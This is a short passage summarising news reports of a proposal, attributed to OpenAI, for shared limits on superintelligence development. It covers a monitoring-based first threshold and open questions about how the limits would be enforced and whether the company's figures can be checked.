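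A company that takes these precautions may fall behind one that does not. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this as a reason for the shared standards it proposed on 30 November. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, so a laboratory with inadequate monitoring would have to improve it before building a more capable system. InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code.
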